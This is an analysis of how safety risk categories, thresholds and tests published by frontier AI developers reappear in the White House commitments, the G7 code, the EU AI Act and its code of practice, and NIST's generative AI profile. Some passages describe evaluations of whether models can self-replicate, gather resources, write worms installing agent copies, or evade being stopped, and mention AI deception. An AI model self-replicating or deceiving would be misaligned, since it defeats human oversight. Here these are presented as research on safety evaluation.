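# How far AI rules and government tests reuse safety categories first set out by AI developers

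## What developers published first, and what counts as adopting it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between March 2023 and May 2024, these three published four voluntary documents naming the dangers they meant to look for in their own models. Three are safety frameworks, policies in which a developer states how dangerous a model's abilities may become before it must add stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards will be.

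Public bodies have since produced rules, guidance and test programmes for the same models. The EU has a law with a code of practice, several US states have statutes, and the British and American governments run institutes that test models. Much of this resembles what the companies had already published, including the focus on the same few dangers (weapons of mass destruction, hacking and models that escape human control) and the idea that a stated level of ability should trigger extra precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

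The resemblance may mean that governments took useful knowledge from the people who had it, or that the firms chose the standards they are judged by. To decide between these readings, one needs to know what the firms wrote, where they got it, and what a government would have to copy for "adoption" to be the right word.

### The four documents

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, which is a developer's report on its model's risks and its own countermeasures. The *GPT-4 System Card* lists twelve risk areas: hallucinations; harmful content; harms of representation, allocation and quality of service (mostly bias); disinformation and influence operations; proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons; privacy; cybersecurity; risky emergent behaviours; interactions with other systems; economic impacts; acceleration; and overreliance.

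OpenAI did not say how capable a model would have to be in any of these categories, including privacy and nuclear proliferation, before the company would hold it back. It drew up the list with help from more than 50 experts, who probed the model in fields that OpenAI chose partly because of problems with earlier systems and partly because users were showing interest in them. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. It thought this way of recruiting had probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms", and in a footnote it declined to present its categories as an optimal taxonomy.

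Anthropic (2023) introduced levels six months later, when version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 19 September. The policy covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic saw two sources of such risk. The first was misuse, for example by people who want help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second was autonomy and replication, in which a model spreads and acts against its designers' intentions, even if nobody means to misuse it.

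Anthropic called its levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A chess program is ASL-1 because it poses no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. The expensive precautions begin at ASL-3. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. The most exact threshold in the policy concerns autonomy. A model counts as ASL-3 if it passes at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that installs copies of an AI agent on poorly secured machines. It passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic also committed to pausing training whenever a model's abilities outran the safeguards for its level.

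OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It has four "Tracked Risk Categories" (cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy), and OpenAI graded each low, medium, high or critical. A model equipped with software tools is "high" in cybersecurity if it can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that score medium or below once safeguards are in place, and to continuing development only of those that score high or below. It called its estimates of where the levels lie speculative.

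Before the framework came out, OpenAI named nearly the same four risks in an update for the UK's AI Safety Summit. OpenAI's Aleksander Madry also listed them in a written statement to US senators while the company was still working on the framework.

OpenAI went from twelve risk areas to four in nine months because the December framework covers only catastrophic risk. OpenAI described it as one part of a wider approach that also addressed bias, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic made a similar disclaimer about misinformation, bias and privacy. Still, anyone who based regulation on the safety frameworks would start from the shorter list.

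The last of the four, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dates from 17 May 2024 and covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), the company set them by tracing the paths by which a model could cause severe harm in a domain, then working out the least ability a model would need to play a part. A model reaches the first level in machine learning research if it could significantly accelerate work at a leading AI laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The framework does not cover persuasion. It also does not cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Google DeepMind said it already tested for and might add later.

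The three sets of levels do not correspond exactly. A commentator pointed out in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade individual capabilities, whereas an ASL is broader. The companies have also kept revising their frameworks. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, as it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

### Categories, thresholds and tests

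People discussing influence tend to confuse three things that a public body could take from these documents. A risk category is a named kind of harm that somebody must assess. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. A test is a procedure for checking whether a model has reached that level.

The example of biological weapons shows how a category, a threshold and a test differ. A legislature uses a category if it requires developers to assess whether their models could help people make such weapons. That statute leaves open how much help is too much, and a developer could comply by assessing the risk and carrying on. The legislature sets a threshold if it also requires stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help a non-expert produce a known pathogen, though nobody yet knows how to tell whether a model has crossed it.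 A government agency runs a test if it recruits biology students, gives half of them the model and a search engine and the other half only the search engine, and has experts mark the instructions that each group writes.

The developers had got to very different points on this path by the time they published.

| Document | Category | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 | Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | None | Experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and compared the time their research took |
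| Anthropic, September 2023 | CBRN, under misuse | ASL-3: access to the model substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | In development with biosecurity experts |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | CBRN | High: the model lets an expert develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in the field enough help to create a CBRN threat | A sketch: biologists and students write instructions for a dangerous agent with and without the model |
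| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biosecurity | "Bio amateur enablement level 1": the model significantly helps a non-expert develop known biological threats, compared with other means | "Early warning evaluations", to follow |

Developers use similar categories but set different thresholds for them. OpenAI's "high" level concerns help to people with limited training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology. Its top level, "critical", covers help that would enable anyone to create a known threat. Google DeepMind's level for amateurs is level 1. Depending on what "non-expert" means, roughly the same ability could be the worst case on one company's scale and the entry level on another's. Anthropic's threshold did not specify whom the model would have to help. Copying the word "biological" into a statute therefore does not determine which threshold applies.

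The developers later converged. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that speaks for several of them, describes an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", meaning the extra help that a model gives to someone without training. The brief also separates capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which put a number on how likely or how severe an outcome may be. This distinction helps when looking for borrowed material. None of the four founding documents set a limit on the probability of mass casualties for biology, so a regulator that sets one has not borrowed it from them, even if it uses the same category.

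Tests were the least complete part of what developers published. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI compared the model with search engines and found that it shortened research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and longer ones tended to contain more errors. The red team did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to build a weapon with the model's help, which would also take materials and laboratory equipment. The December framework describes a more carefully designed test, with groups of biologists and undergraduates and a control condition, but OpenAI offered it only as an illustration and wrote "X%" where the results would go. Anthropic chose not to publish its first work on biological tests and wrote that there were "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the problem. So in this period a government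 could easily borrow a category for biological weapons and, with some effort, a threshold, but it would have found little that amounted to a finished test.

Whoever writes the test has a good deal of control over the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for autonomy is a score of half the tasks on a list, so replacing them with harder tasks raises the threshold without changing the policy's wording. Anthropic expected its first five tasks to change substantially. Thresholds for biology are less exact, but the examiner has similar control over them, because the examiner decides how large a difference between two groups of students counts as "significantly enabling a non-expert."

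### Whose ideas were they?

Not all of this originated with developers, and not every later appearance in a public document counts as borrowing.

CBRN is a government term from arms control and civil defence, and governments had negotiated treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons decades before anyone trained a language model. When OpenAI needed a definition of proliferation for the GPT-4 system card, it used NATO's, which refers to three of those treaties. The experts who probed the model also came from arms control and civil defence. OpenAI hand-picked them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Anthropic, too, loosely based its levels on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for handling dangerous biological materials.

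Red teaming, in which a group plays the attacker to find a system's weaknesses, comes from military exercises and computer security. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its use of the term differed from the traditional one in cybersecurity.

Some of the tests also came from outside the companies. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, did the preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. The centre's evaluation team, ARC Evals, later advised Anthropic on its autonomy tasks. Anthropic credited the idea of a responsible scaling policy to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. The team is now called METR, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the concept of such policies to the team's own work in 2023.

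Governments also influenced the frameworks, so in 2023 ideas did not pass only from companies to states. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of emerging proposals from the UK, the EU and the US, as well as ARC Evals' work. The British government then advocated "responsible capability scaling", which Anthropic welcomed in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, presenting its own policy as an example. By May 2024 Google DeepMind was using the British phrase to describe its framework's purpose, and a footnote cites the UK government's paper first, then METR, Anthropic and OpenAI.

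The firms can claim credit for the package. They took a short list of dangers, assigned levels to them, tied those levels to safeguards and a promise to stop, and set a schedule for checking. METR helped design the package, but the firms filled in the details and issued it under their own names.

If a statute and a safety framework both mention CBRN, they may simply have drawn on the same earlier source, so the resemblance is weak evidence of adoption. Industry consensus adds little to it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists CBRN and advanced cyber threats among the domains on which agreement was emerging, but a national security official could have named both unaided. Details that could easily have been different are better evidence. Anthropic promised to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training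 computation, adjusted for better methods), OpenAI at every twofold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. If one of these numbers appeared in a regulation, there would be little doubt that it came from the developer. Pairing weapons with self-replicating models is evidence of intermediate strength, as is measuring danger against what a search engine already offers.

### Capture and expertise transfer

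Critics who think it is bad for governments to reuse developers' safety categories usually speak of regulatory capture, often without saying what would count as an instance. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that officials write without any help from companies is an ordinary policy failure, and a rule that companies lobby for is not capture if it serves the public.

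The definition covers rules that are too weak as well as the older textbook case of rules so heavy that they keep out new competitors. Wei and colleagues also insist that not all industry influence is capture. Some participation is inevitable, and they think it is desirable when it gives regulators technical knowledge and a view of what happens inside companies, which are both particularly important in AI.

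This standard is hard to meet. Showing that a regulation reproduces an Anthropic threshold would establish only influence. One would still have to show that the public is worse off than it would have been with some other threshold, and people disagree about what AI regulation is for.

The rival description is expertise transfer, in which a public body takes over knowledge that firms hold and keeps the power to change, test or reject it. Keeping that power is the more important part of the definition. A government could also give its power away to the firms and still end up with a decent rule. That would be neither capture nor transfer, but it would leave the public dependent on the firms' continued good judgement.

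Three questions help to tell the two apart in a particular case.

1. What did the public body take over: a category, a threshold or a test? A shared category is compatible with either account, and may not even be borrowed material. A shared threshold says more about influence. A test from the developer's own hands should worry people most, for the reason given by Anthropic's list of tasks: the author of the test can move the threshold without touching the rule.

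2. Who decides its content now? If expertise transfer is the right description, officials can add or strike out a category without a developer's consent, and they, or testers of their choosing, can run the test on the model themselves. Capture predicts that the developer keeps these powers behind a public façade. The law names the harm, the company says how much of it is too much and revises the figure when it likes, and the company marks the paper. OpenAI's December 2023 framework is a useful baseline. There the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promised outside audits and government access for testing, but gave no outsider a vote.

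3. What did the public body add or leave out? A body that uses borrowed knowledge for its own purposes should depart from the original somewhere, and some of the departures should be inconvenient for the firms. Capture predicts gaps in the places where regulation would cost them most. The drop from twelve risk areas to four is the obvious thing to check, because bias, privacy, economic impacts and overreliance all appear in the GPT-4 system card and none is a category in the safety frameworks. Their absence from a public list is weak evidence taken alone, since the same government may deal with privacy or discrimination under another law. It becomes stronger evidence if no other law covers them and the public body took the short list as it stood.

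## From company pledges in 2023 to the EU AI Act's list of risks

One public list of AI risks predates all the safety frameworks. On 21 July 2023, two months before Anthropic introduced its levels, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The first commitment listed five risks, which reappear in a G7 code of conduct that October, a passage of the EU's 2024 AI Act and, heavily rewritten, the EU's 2025 code of practice for complying with the Act. Enough of the wording survived that readers can trace it closely through these documents.

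The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments in full. In the first, the companies promised to red-team major new models, using both their own staff and outsiders. They would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber capabilities, models that use tools and control physical systems, models that copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

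These categories have no thresholds. Ee and O'Brien pointed out soon afterwards, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model.

### Four versions

The second text is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which the G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued on 30 October 2023. The code is voluntary, and its first action lists seven risks. The third text is Recital 110 in the preamble of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page. A recital explains what legislators had in mind and helps courts interpret a law's articles, but it imposes no duties by itself. The fourth is Appendix 1.4 of the EU Code of Practice, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It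 names four risks that companies following the Code must assess.

Quotation marks in the table enclose exact words.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | Code of Practice, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use"; nuclear weapons absent | Adds nuclear weapons and "non-state actors"; "design acquisition" loses its comma | Keeps nuclear weapons and "design acquisition"; drops non-state actors | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors"; adds greater impact, release and distribution |
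| Cyber | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use"; proviso about defensive uses | Adds "offensive"; "aid" becomes "enable"; keeps the proviso | Keeps "offensive" and the three activities; drops the proviso | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling" |
| Tools and physical systems | "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure"; places the item under health and safety | Keeps the infrastructure; drops the health and safety label | No longer a risk of its own; now a possible source of risk |
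| Replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "training other models" | Same as the G7 | "self-replication", as one possible cause of loss of control |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Adds breaches of the law, including on privacy | Keeps "harmful bias and discrimination"; drops breaches of the law | No longer a risk of its own; now a possible source of risk |
| Disinformation and privacy | Absent from this list | "facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Same phrase | Partly under "harmful manipulation", a new risk |
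| Chain reactions | Absent | Effects on up to "an entire city" | Same as the G7 | A feature that can contribute to making a risk systemic |

All four texts use "barriers to entry", an economist's term for whatever keeps newcomers out of a market. The G7 added nuclear weapons and non-state actors to the category that contains the phrase, and EU legislators kept nuclear weapons but dropped non-state actors. The Code uses the phrase twice, for weapons and for cyberattacks, with "significantly" in front of it. "Significantly" is the closest any of the four lists comes to a threshold, and the appendix doesn't say how to measure it.

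"Vulnerability discovery" and "operational use" also lasted until 2025. The White House version of this item ends with a proviso that cyber capabilities could have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system. The G7 kept the proviso, but EU legislators removed it. Companies had some reason to regret the removal, since the proviso would help defend the release of a model that is good at finding security holes.

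Tool use survived two rounds of redrafting almost intact, but the Code's drafters then moved it, along with control of physical systems and bias, to a long appendix of things that might cause a systemic risk. Privacy and non-discrimination remain among the examples that companies are to draw on when they look for further risks, but they are not among the four risks that every assessment must cover. "Self-replicate" kept a more prominent place, because self-replication is listed as a possible cause of loss of control, which is one of the four. The G7's phrase about models "training other models" also carries over there, as AI that autonomously creates or improves other AI.

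Some of the risks in the recital do not come from the two earlier lists. EU legislators opened the passage with risks they chose themselves, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. The borrowed list that follows begins with an item that neither earlier list has: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words are in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The phrase "human intent" reappears in the Code's definition of loss of control.

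The Code's drafters rewrote more than anyone before them, but their final list looks more like a company's. The recital lists eight items and attributes them to "international approaches". The Code lists CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which correspond one for one to CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy in OpenAI's December 2023 framework. The resemblance is in which risks the drafters selected, so comparing phrases alone would miss it. This does not show that anyone copied OpenAI. Independent experts chaired the drafting and took comments from civil society as well as from the companies.

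### What the shared wording proves

The White House list refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code omits the comma after "design", leaving "design acquisition", which is hard to make sense of as an activity. The recital has the same error, which suggests copying. Scholars use shared mistakes in the same way to trace which manuscript derives from which, because two scribes are less likely to make the same slip independently than to choose the same sensible phrase.

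The same sentence contains a second trace of the G7 text. The G7 wrote of lower barriers "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital has "including for weapons development", as if someone had deleted only the mention of non-state actors. The 31-word item on chain reactions, which ends with the odd phrase "an entire domain activity or an entire community", is identical in both texts.

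The earlier step is just as clear, because the G7 reproduced all 21 words of the proviso about defensive uses. The final step is explicit, since the opening of Appendix 1.4 cites recital 110.

So governments copied from one another, and they intended something like this. According to the White House fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), American officials had consulted 20 governments about the commitments, which they wanted to support the G7's work. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also linked the commitments to the G7's work in a statement the day they were announced, quoted in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) likewise describes the G7 code as building on its members'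 existing policies.

The direction of copying is less certain for the items that first appear in the G7 code. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* reports that the Commission had worked on the code with its G7 partners since announcing the idea on 31 May 2023. The EU was negotiating the AI Act in the same months, so European officials may have written the item on chain reactions for the G7 and then reused it in the Act. The sentence about weapons could not have originated this way, because the White House had published it in July.

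The AI Act's recital attributes the list to "international approaches". This is accurate but incomplete, because the Act does not mention that seven companies had agreed to an earlier version with the American government.

### Who wrote the first list?

Of the companies' four founding documents, only the GPT-4 system card could have been the source of the White House's list of five risks, because the safety frameworks came later. All five risks have a counterpart among the card's twelve areas, with self-replication falling under risky emergent behaviours.

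The public record of the negotiation is short. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return within a month with ideas for rules for their industry. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran AI policy, then had his office work with the companies on a document listing what they might agree to. This account comes from *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based partly on interviews with Reed. On 9 June the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, described the companies as "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023).

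The White House and the companies tended to credit each other. Zients presented the commitments as the companies' initiative, while Meta described a "White House-led process" and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* described one "coordinated by the White House". These accounts do not show who proposed the five risks or chose the wording. Either a company lawyer or a National Security Council official could have written "barriers to entry", for example.

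There is good evidence that people in government were already worried about weapons and hacking. Ee and O'Brien mention senior cybersecurity officials who feared that attackers would use AI, and two senators who had proposed a bill on whether AI could help people develop bioweapons. Reed had also heard from critics of the industry. That spring, three people from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, warned him that AI tools would soon exploit holes in computer code in an instant and imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. For these subjects, a common source is enough to explain the resemblance to the companies' lists.

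Self-replication is a better clue to whether officials borrowed categories from developers. Ee and O'Brien's examples of official concern include hackers, elections, pathogens and the theft of models, but not models that copy themselves. By then, OpenAI had already published the result of ARC Evals' test of GPT-4. ARC Evals had connected the model to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It then asked whether such a system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The result was negative but provisional, because the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version.

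Four months later, the White House list included "self-replicate". OpenAI, one of the companies that had commissioned such work, took part in the talks. The idea could plausibly have reached the list through the companies, though an official could also have read the system card without their help. Even if the idea came through OpenAI, an outside group did the testing, and the list includes only the subject of that group's test.

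The July 2023 arrangement left nearly all decisions to the companies. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the White House had no exact plan for enforcing the commitments, and Zients conceded that legislation was necessary. In the second commitment, the companies also agreed to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. Five days after the announcement, four of them launched the Frontier Model Forum.

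### How well the companies kept their commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Eight of these companies joined in September 2023 and one, Apple, in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

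The average was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for third-party reporting, which means rewarding outsiders for finding flaws. Eight companies scored zero on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The 92.2% average for watermarking is inflated because companies with no audio or image models received full marks. Those that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

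A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have done the work without publishing it. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required publication, and companies have good reasons to keep some details of how they guard model weights private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They were generous elsewhere, giving Meta its point for protecting children because of its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They blame much of the difficulty on how vague the commitments are, and recommend that future ones state what evidence would show that a company has complied.

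One of the 30 indicators measures whether a company's red-teaming covered every risk area named in the first commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it. The other five original signatories had not shown publicly that they tested for all five risks, 17 months after promising to do so and several months after the EU put its version of the list into the AI Act. OpenAI had already examined most of these risks for the GPT-4 system card before signing the pledge, so its point on this indicator is poor evidence that the pledge changed its behavior.

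## The twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile

On 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their White House commitments, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards, to write a companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The companion would cover generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST published it in July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*.

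Like the GPT-4 system card, the profile lists twelve risks, and most of them have a counterpart on OpenAI's list. The draft and the references suggest that NIST did not simply copy that list.

### Drafting and present status

NIST's publication record lists eight authors for the profile, Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), identified in the acknowledgements as NIST staff and guest researchers. They drew on the Generative AI Public Working Group, which NIST ran through an online workspace and described as open to views from anyone. The group focused on governance, testing before deployment, disclosing incidents, and tracing where content came from (content provenance).

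In its April 2024 draft, NIST called the group's process "consensus-driven" and said the group had identified the twelve risks. NIST left both statements out of the final version's introduction. In both versions, NIST thanks the group without naming its members, so neither version shows how many worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or what those companies asked for.

NIST took public comments on the draft until 2 June 2024. It asked whether to sort the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by humans and effects on society. The final version keeps a single list but includes a similar grouping in a footnote, which NIST based partly on an international scientific report published by the British government.

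President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. This had little direct effect on the profile's users, because the profile was always voluntary. NIST still listed it in April 2026, when it last updated the publication record. In *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine counts more than 400 suggested actions in the profile and says companies that adopt them may be able to cite this in their defence if sued for negligence or bias.

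### The two lists compared

| NIST profile, July 2024 | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | NIST leaves out conventional weapons |
| Confabulation | Hallucinations | The name |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Harmful content | Little |
| Data privacy | Privacy | NIST adds consent to the use of personal data in training |
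| Environmental impacts | None | |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | NIST adds outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance | NIST adds needless distrust and emotional entanglement |
| Information integrity | Disinformation and influence operations | NIST adds unintentional falsehoods |
| Information security | Cybersecurity | NIST adds attacks on the AI system itself |
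| Intellectual property | None | |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Part of harmful content | NIST concentrates on sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults |
| Value chain and component integration | None | |
| None | Risky emergent behaviours | |
| None | Interactions with other systems | |
| None | Economic impacts | NIST mentions labour markets in passing |
| None | Acceleration | |

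Nine of NIST's twelve risks correspond at least roughly to eight of OpenAI's twelve areas. The equal totals are a coincidence, since the entries do not match one to one.

Some of the differences reflect the intended readers. OpenAI was reporting on one of its own models, whereas NIST was writing for any organisation that builds, buys or uses generative AI. A hospital that buys a chatbot built on another company's model needs to know what data and software went into it, which is NIST's value chain risk. OpenAI is usually the supplier. Acceleration, by contrast, concerns a race between developers, which the hospital cannot influence.

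Two of the risks NIST added, environmental impact and intellectual property, are awkward for developers. Training large models uses a great deal of energy, and NIST repeats an estimate that training one large language model emits about as much carbon as 300 return flights across the United States. NIST also says a model could infringe copyright by reproducing protected material from its training data, though it notes that courts were still debating the law. NIST would have had little reason to add either risk if it had simply adopted the developers' concerns.

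The most important omission is risky emergent behaviour, OpenAI's heading for models that pursue their own plans or acquire resources. All three developers had put this autonomy risk in their safety frameworks. NIST's April draft had something close to it in the definition of human-AI configuration, which included misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". By July NIST had removed those words, explaining that it was covering risks with existing empirical evidence and leaving out speculative ones that might arise in more advanced systems. The reference list still contains two papers on deception by AI, but none of the twelve risk descriptions links to them.

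The profile also has no capability thresholds of its own. NIST suggests that organisations set "minimum thresholds" for approving a deployment, plan tests for weapons and cyber capabilities before they develop highly capable models, and plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable. These steps resemble a safety framework in outline, but each organisation sets every threshold itself and decides what "unacceptable" means.

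### "Confabulation" instead of "hallucination"

Developers usually call it hallucination when a model confidently produces something false. NIST preferred "confabulation", explaining in the April draft that "hallucination" can suggest that a machine is conscious or means to deceive. Treating machines as human is also one of the risks in the profile. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith and colleagues, 2023) is among the papers NIST cited. In the final version, NIST attributes the objection to "hallucination" to "some commenters", although it had made the same point before the comment period.

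OpenAI's GPT-4 system card uses the term "hallucination" but acknowledges that it might encourage people to think of the model as human. NIST's replacement, "confabulation", also describes something that happens to people, but it is arguably more accurate. Doctors use it for patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections without intending to deceive, which is a better analogy for a language model than seeing things that are not there.

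The category stayed almost the same under its new name. The change in NIST's explanation matters more, because it gives developers less of an excuse. In April NIST wrote that confabulations were "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and blamed them on training models to predict the next word. By July it called them "a natural result of the way generative models are designed".

### Where the references come from

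The profile's reference list has 104 entries. This count groups them by publisher or by the lead author's employer. About 15 come from OpenAI or from Google and its subsidiaries, and Anthropic published none. About 45 come from universities and 17 from public bodies, including ten from NIST itself. The rest are mainly by journalists, think tanks, non-profits and other companies.

The next table counts the works that NIST links to in its description of each risk. The counts are approximate because some papers have authors from several places and a few links could belong to either of two neighbouring risks. Works cited under two risks are counted twice.

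| Risk | OpenAI or Google | Universities | Public bodies | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Confabulation | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Data privacy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bias or homogenization | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Human-AI configuration | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Information integrity | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
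| Information security | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Intellectual property | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obscene or abusive content | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Value chain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Developers wrote a larger share of NIST's sources on privacy than of its sources on CBRN, and they wrote both of those on intellectual property, a risk that OpenAI's list lacks. If NIST had relied on developers to decide which catastrophes to include, we would expect their work to be most prominent under CBRN. Research by developers can also be unfavourable to them. Several of these sources are by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google, who showed that models can memorise their training data and that an attacker can extract it.

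The CBRN passage in the April draft does contain direct evidence that NIST used the system card. NIST described how red teamers had prompted GPT-4 for information on routes to proliferation, vulnerable targets and companies that could build a weapon, and it linked to the card. In the final version, NIST replaced this account with a report that language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries", linking to one experiment by OpenAI and one by the think tank RAND. The developers' early documents also used search engines as the baseline, so here NIST appears to have adopted part of their method as well as the category. RAND's experiment gave it a source outside the companies. The finding covers models available by mid-2024 and is weak evidence about later ones.

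This shows that the drafters had read the system card, but they may not have taken their list from it, because both lists may have an older common source. The best candidate is *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in December 2021, 15 months before the system card. The paper covers discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use and people placing too much trust in humanlike systems. It also covers two harms missing from OpenAI's list: environmental harm, which has its own entry in NIST's profile, and damage to creative economies, which the profile mentions.

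NIST's reference list includes that paper and two later ones by Weidinger's group. It also includes a taxonomy of harms led by Google researchers and a university team's taxonomy of privacy risks. By 2023, anyone listing what can go wrong with a language model had several earlier lists to consult. If NIST and the developers' safety frameworks drew on a common source, industry would still have played some part, because DeepMind is a developer too. But Weidinger's first taxonomy was a research paper that did not tie safeguards to levels of danger, and it came out nearly two years before the safety frameworks.

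Some of the wording more likely came from the White House than from a developer's document. The April draft defined the CBRN risk as "lowered barriers to entry" to dangerous information, the phrase used in the companies' White House commitments. The executive order has a close variant, describing models that lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to such weapons and that automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". NIST's definition of information security pairs discovery and exploitation in much the same way. The drafters were carrying out the order and would have had it in front of them.

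### Misuse guidance closer to the safety frameworks

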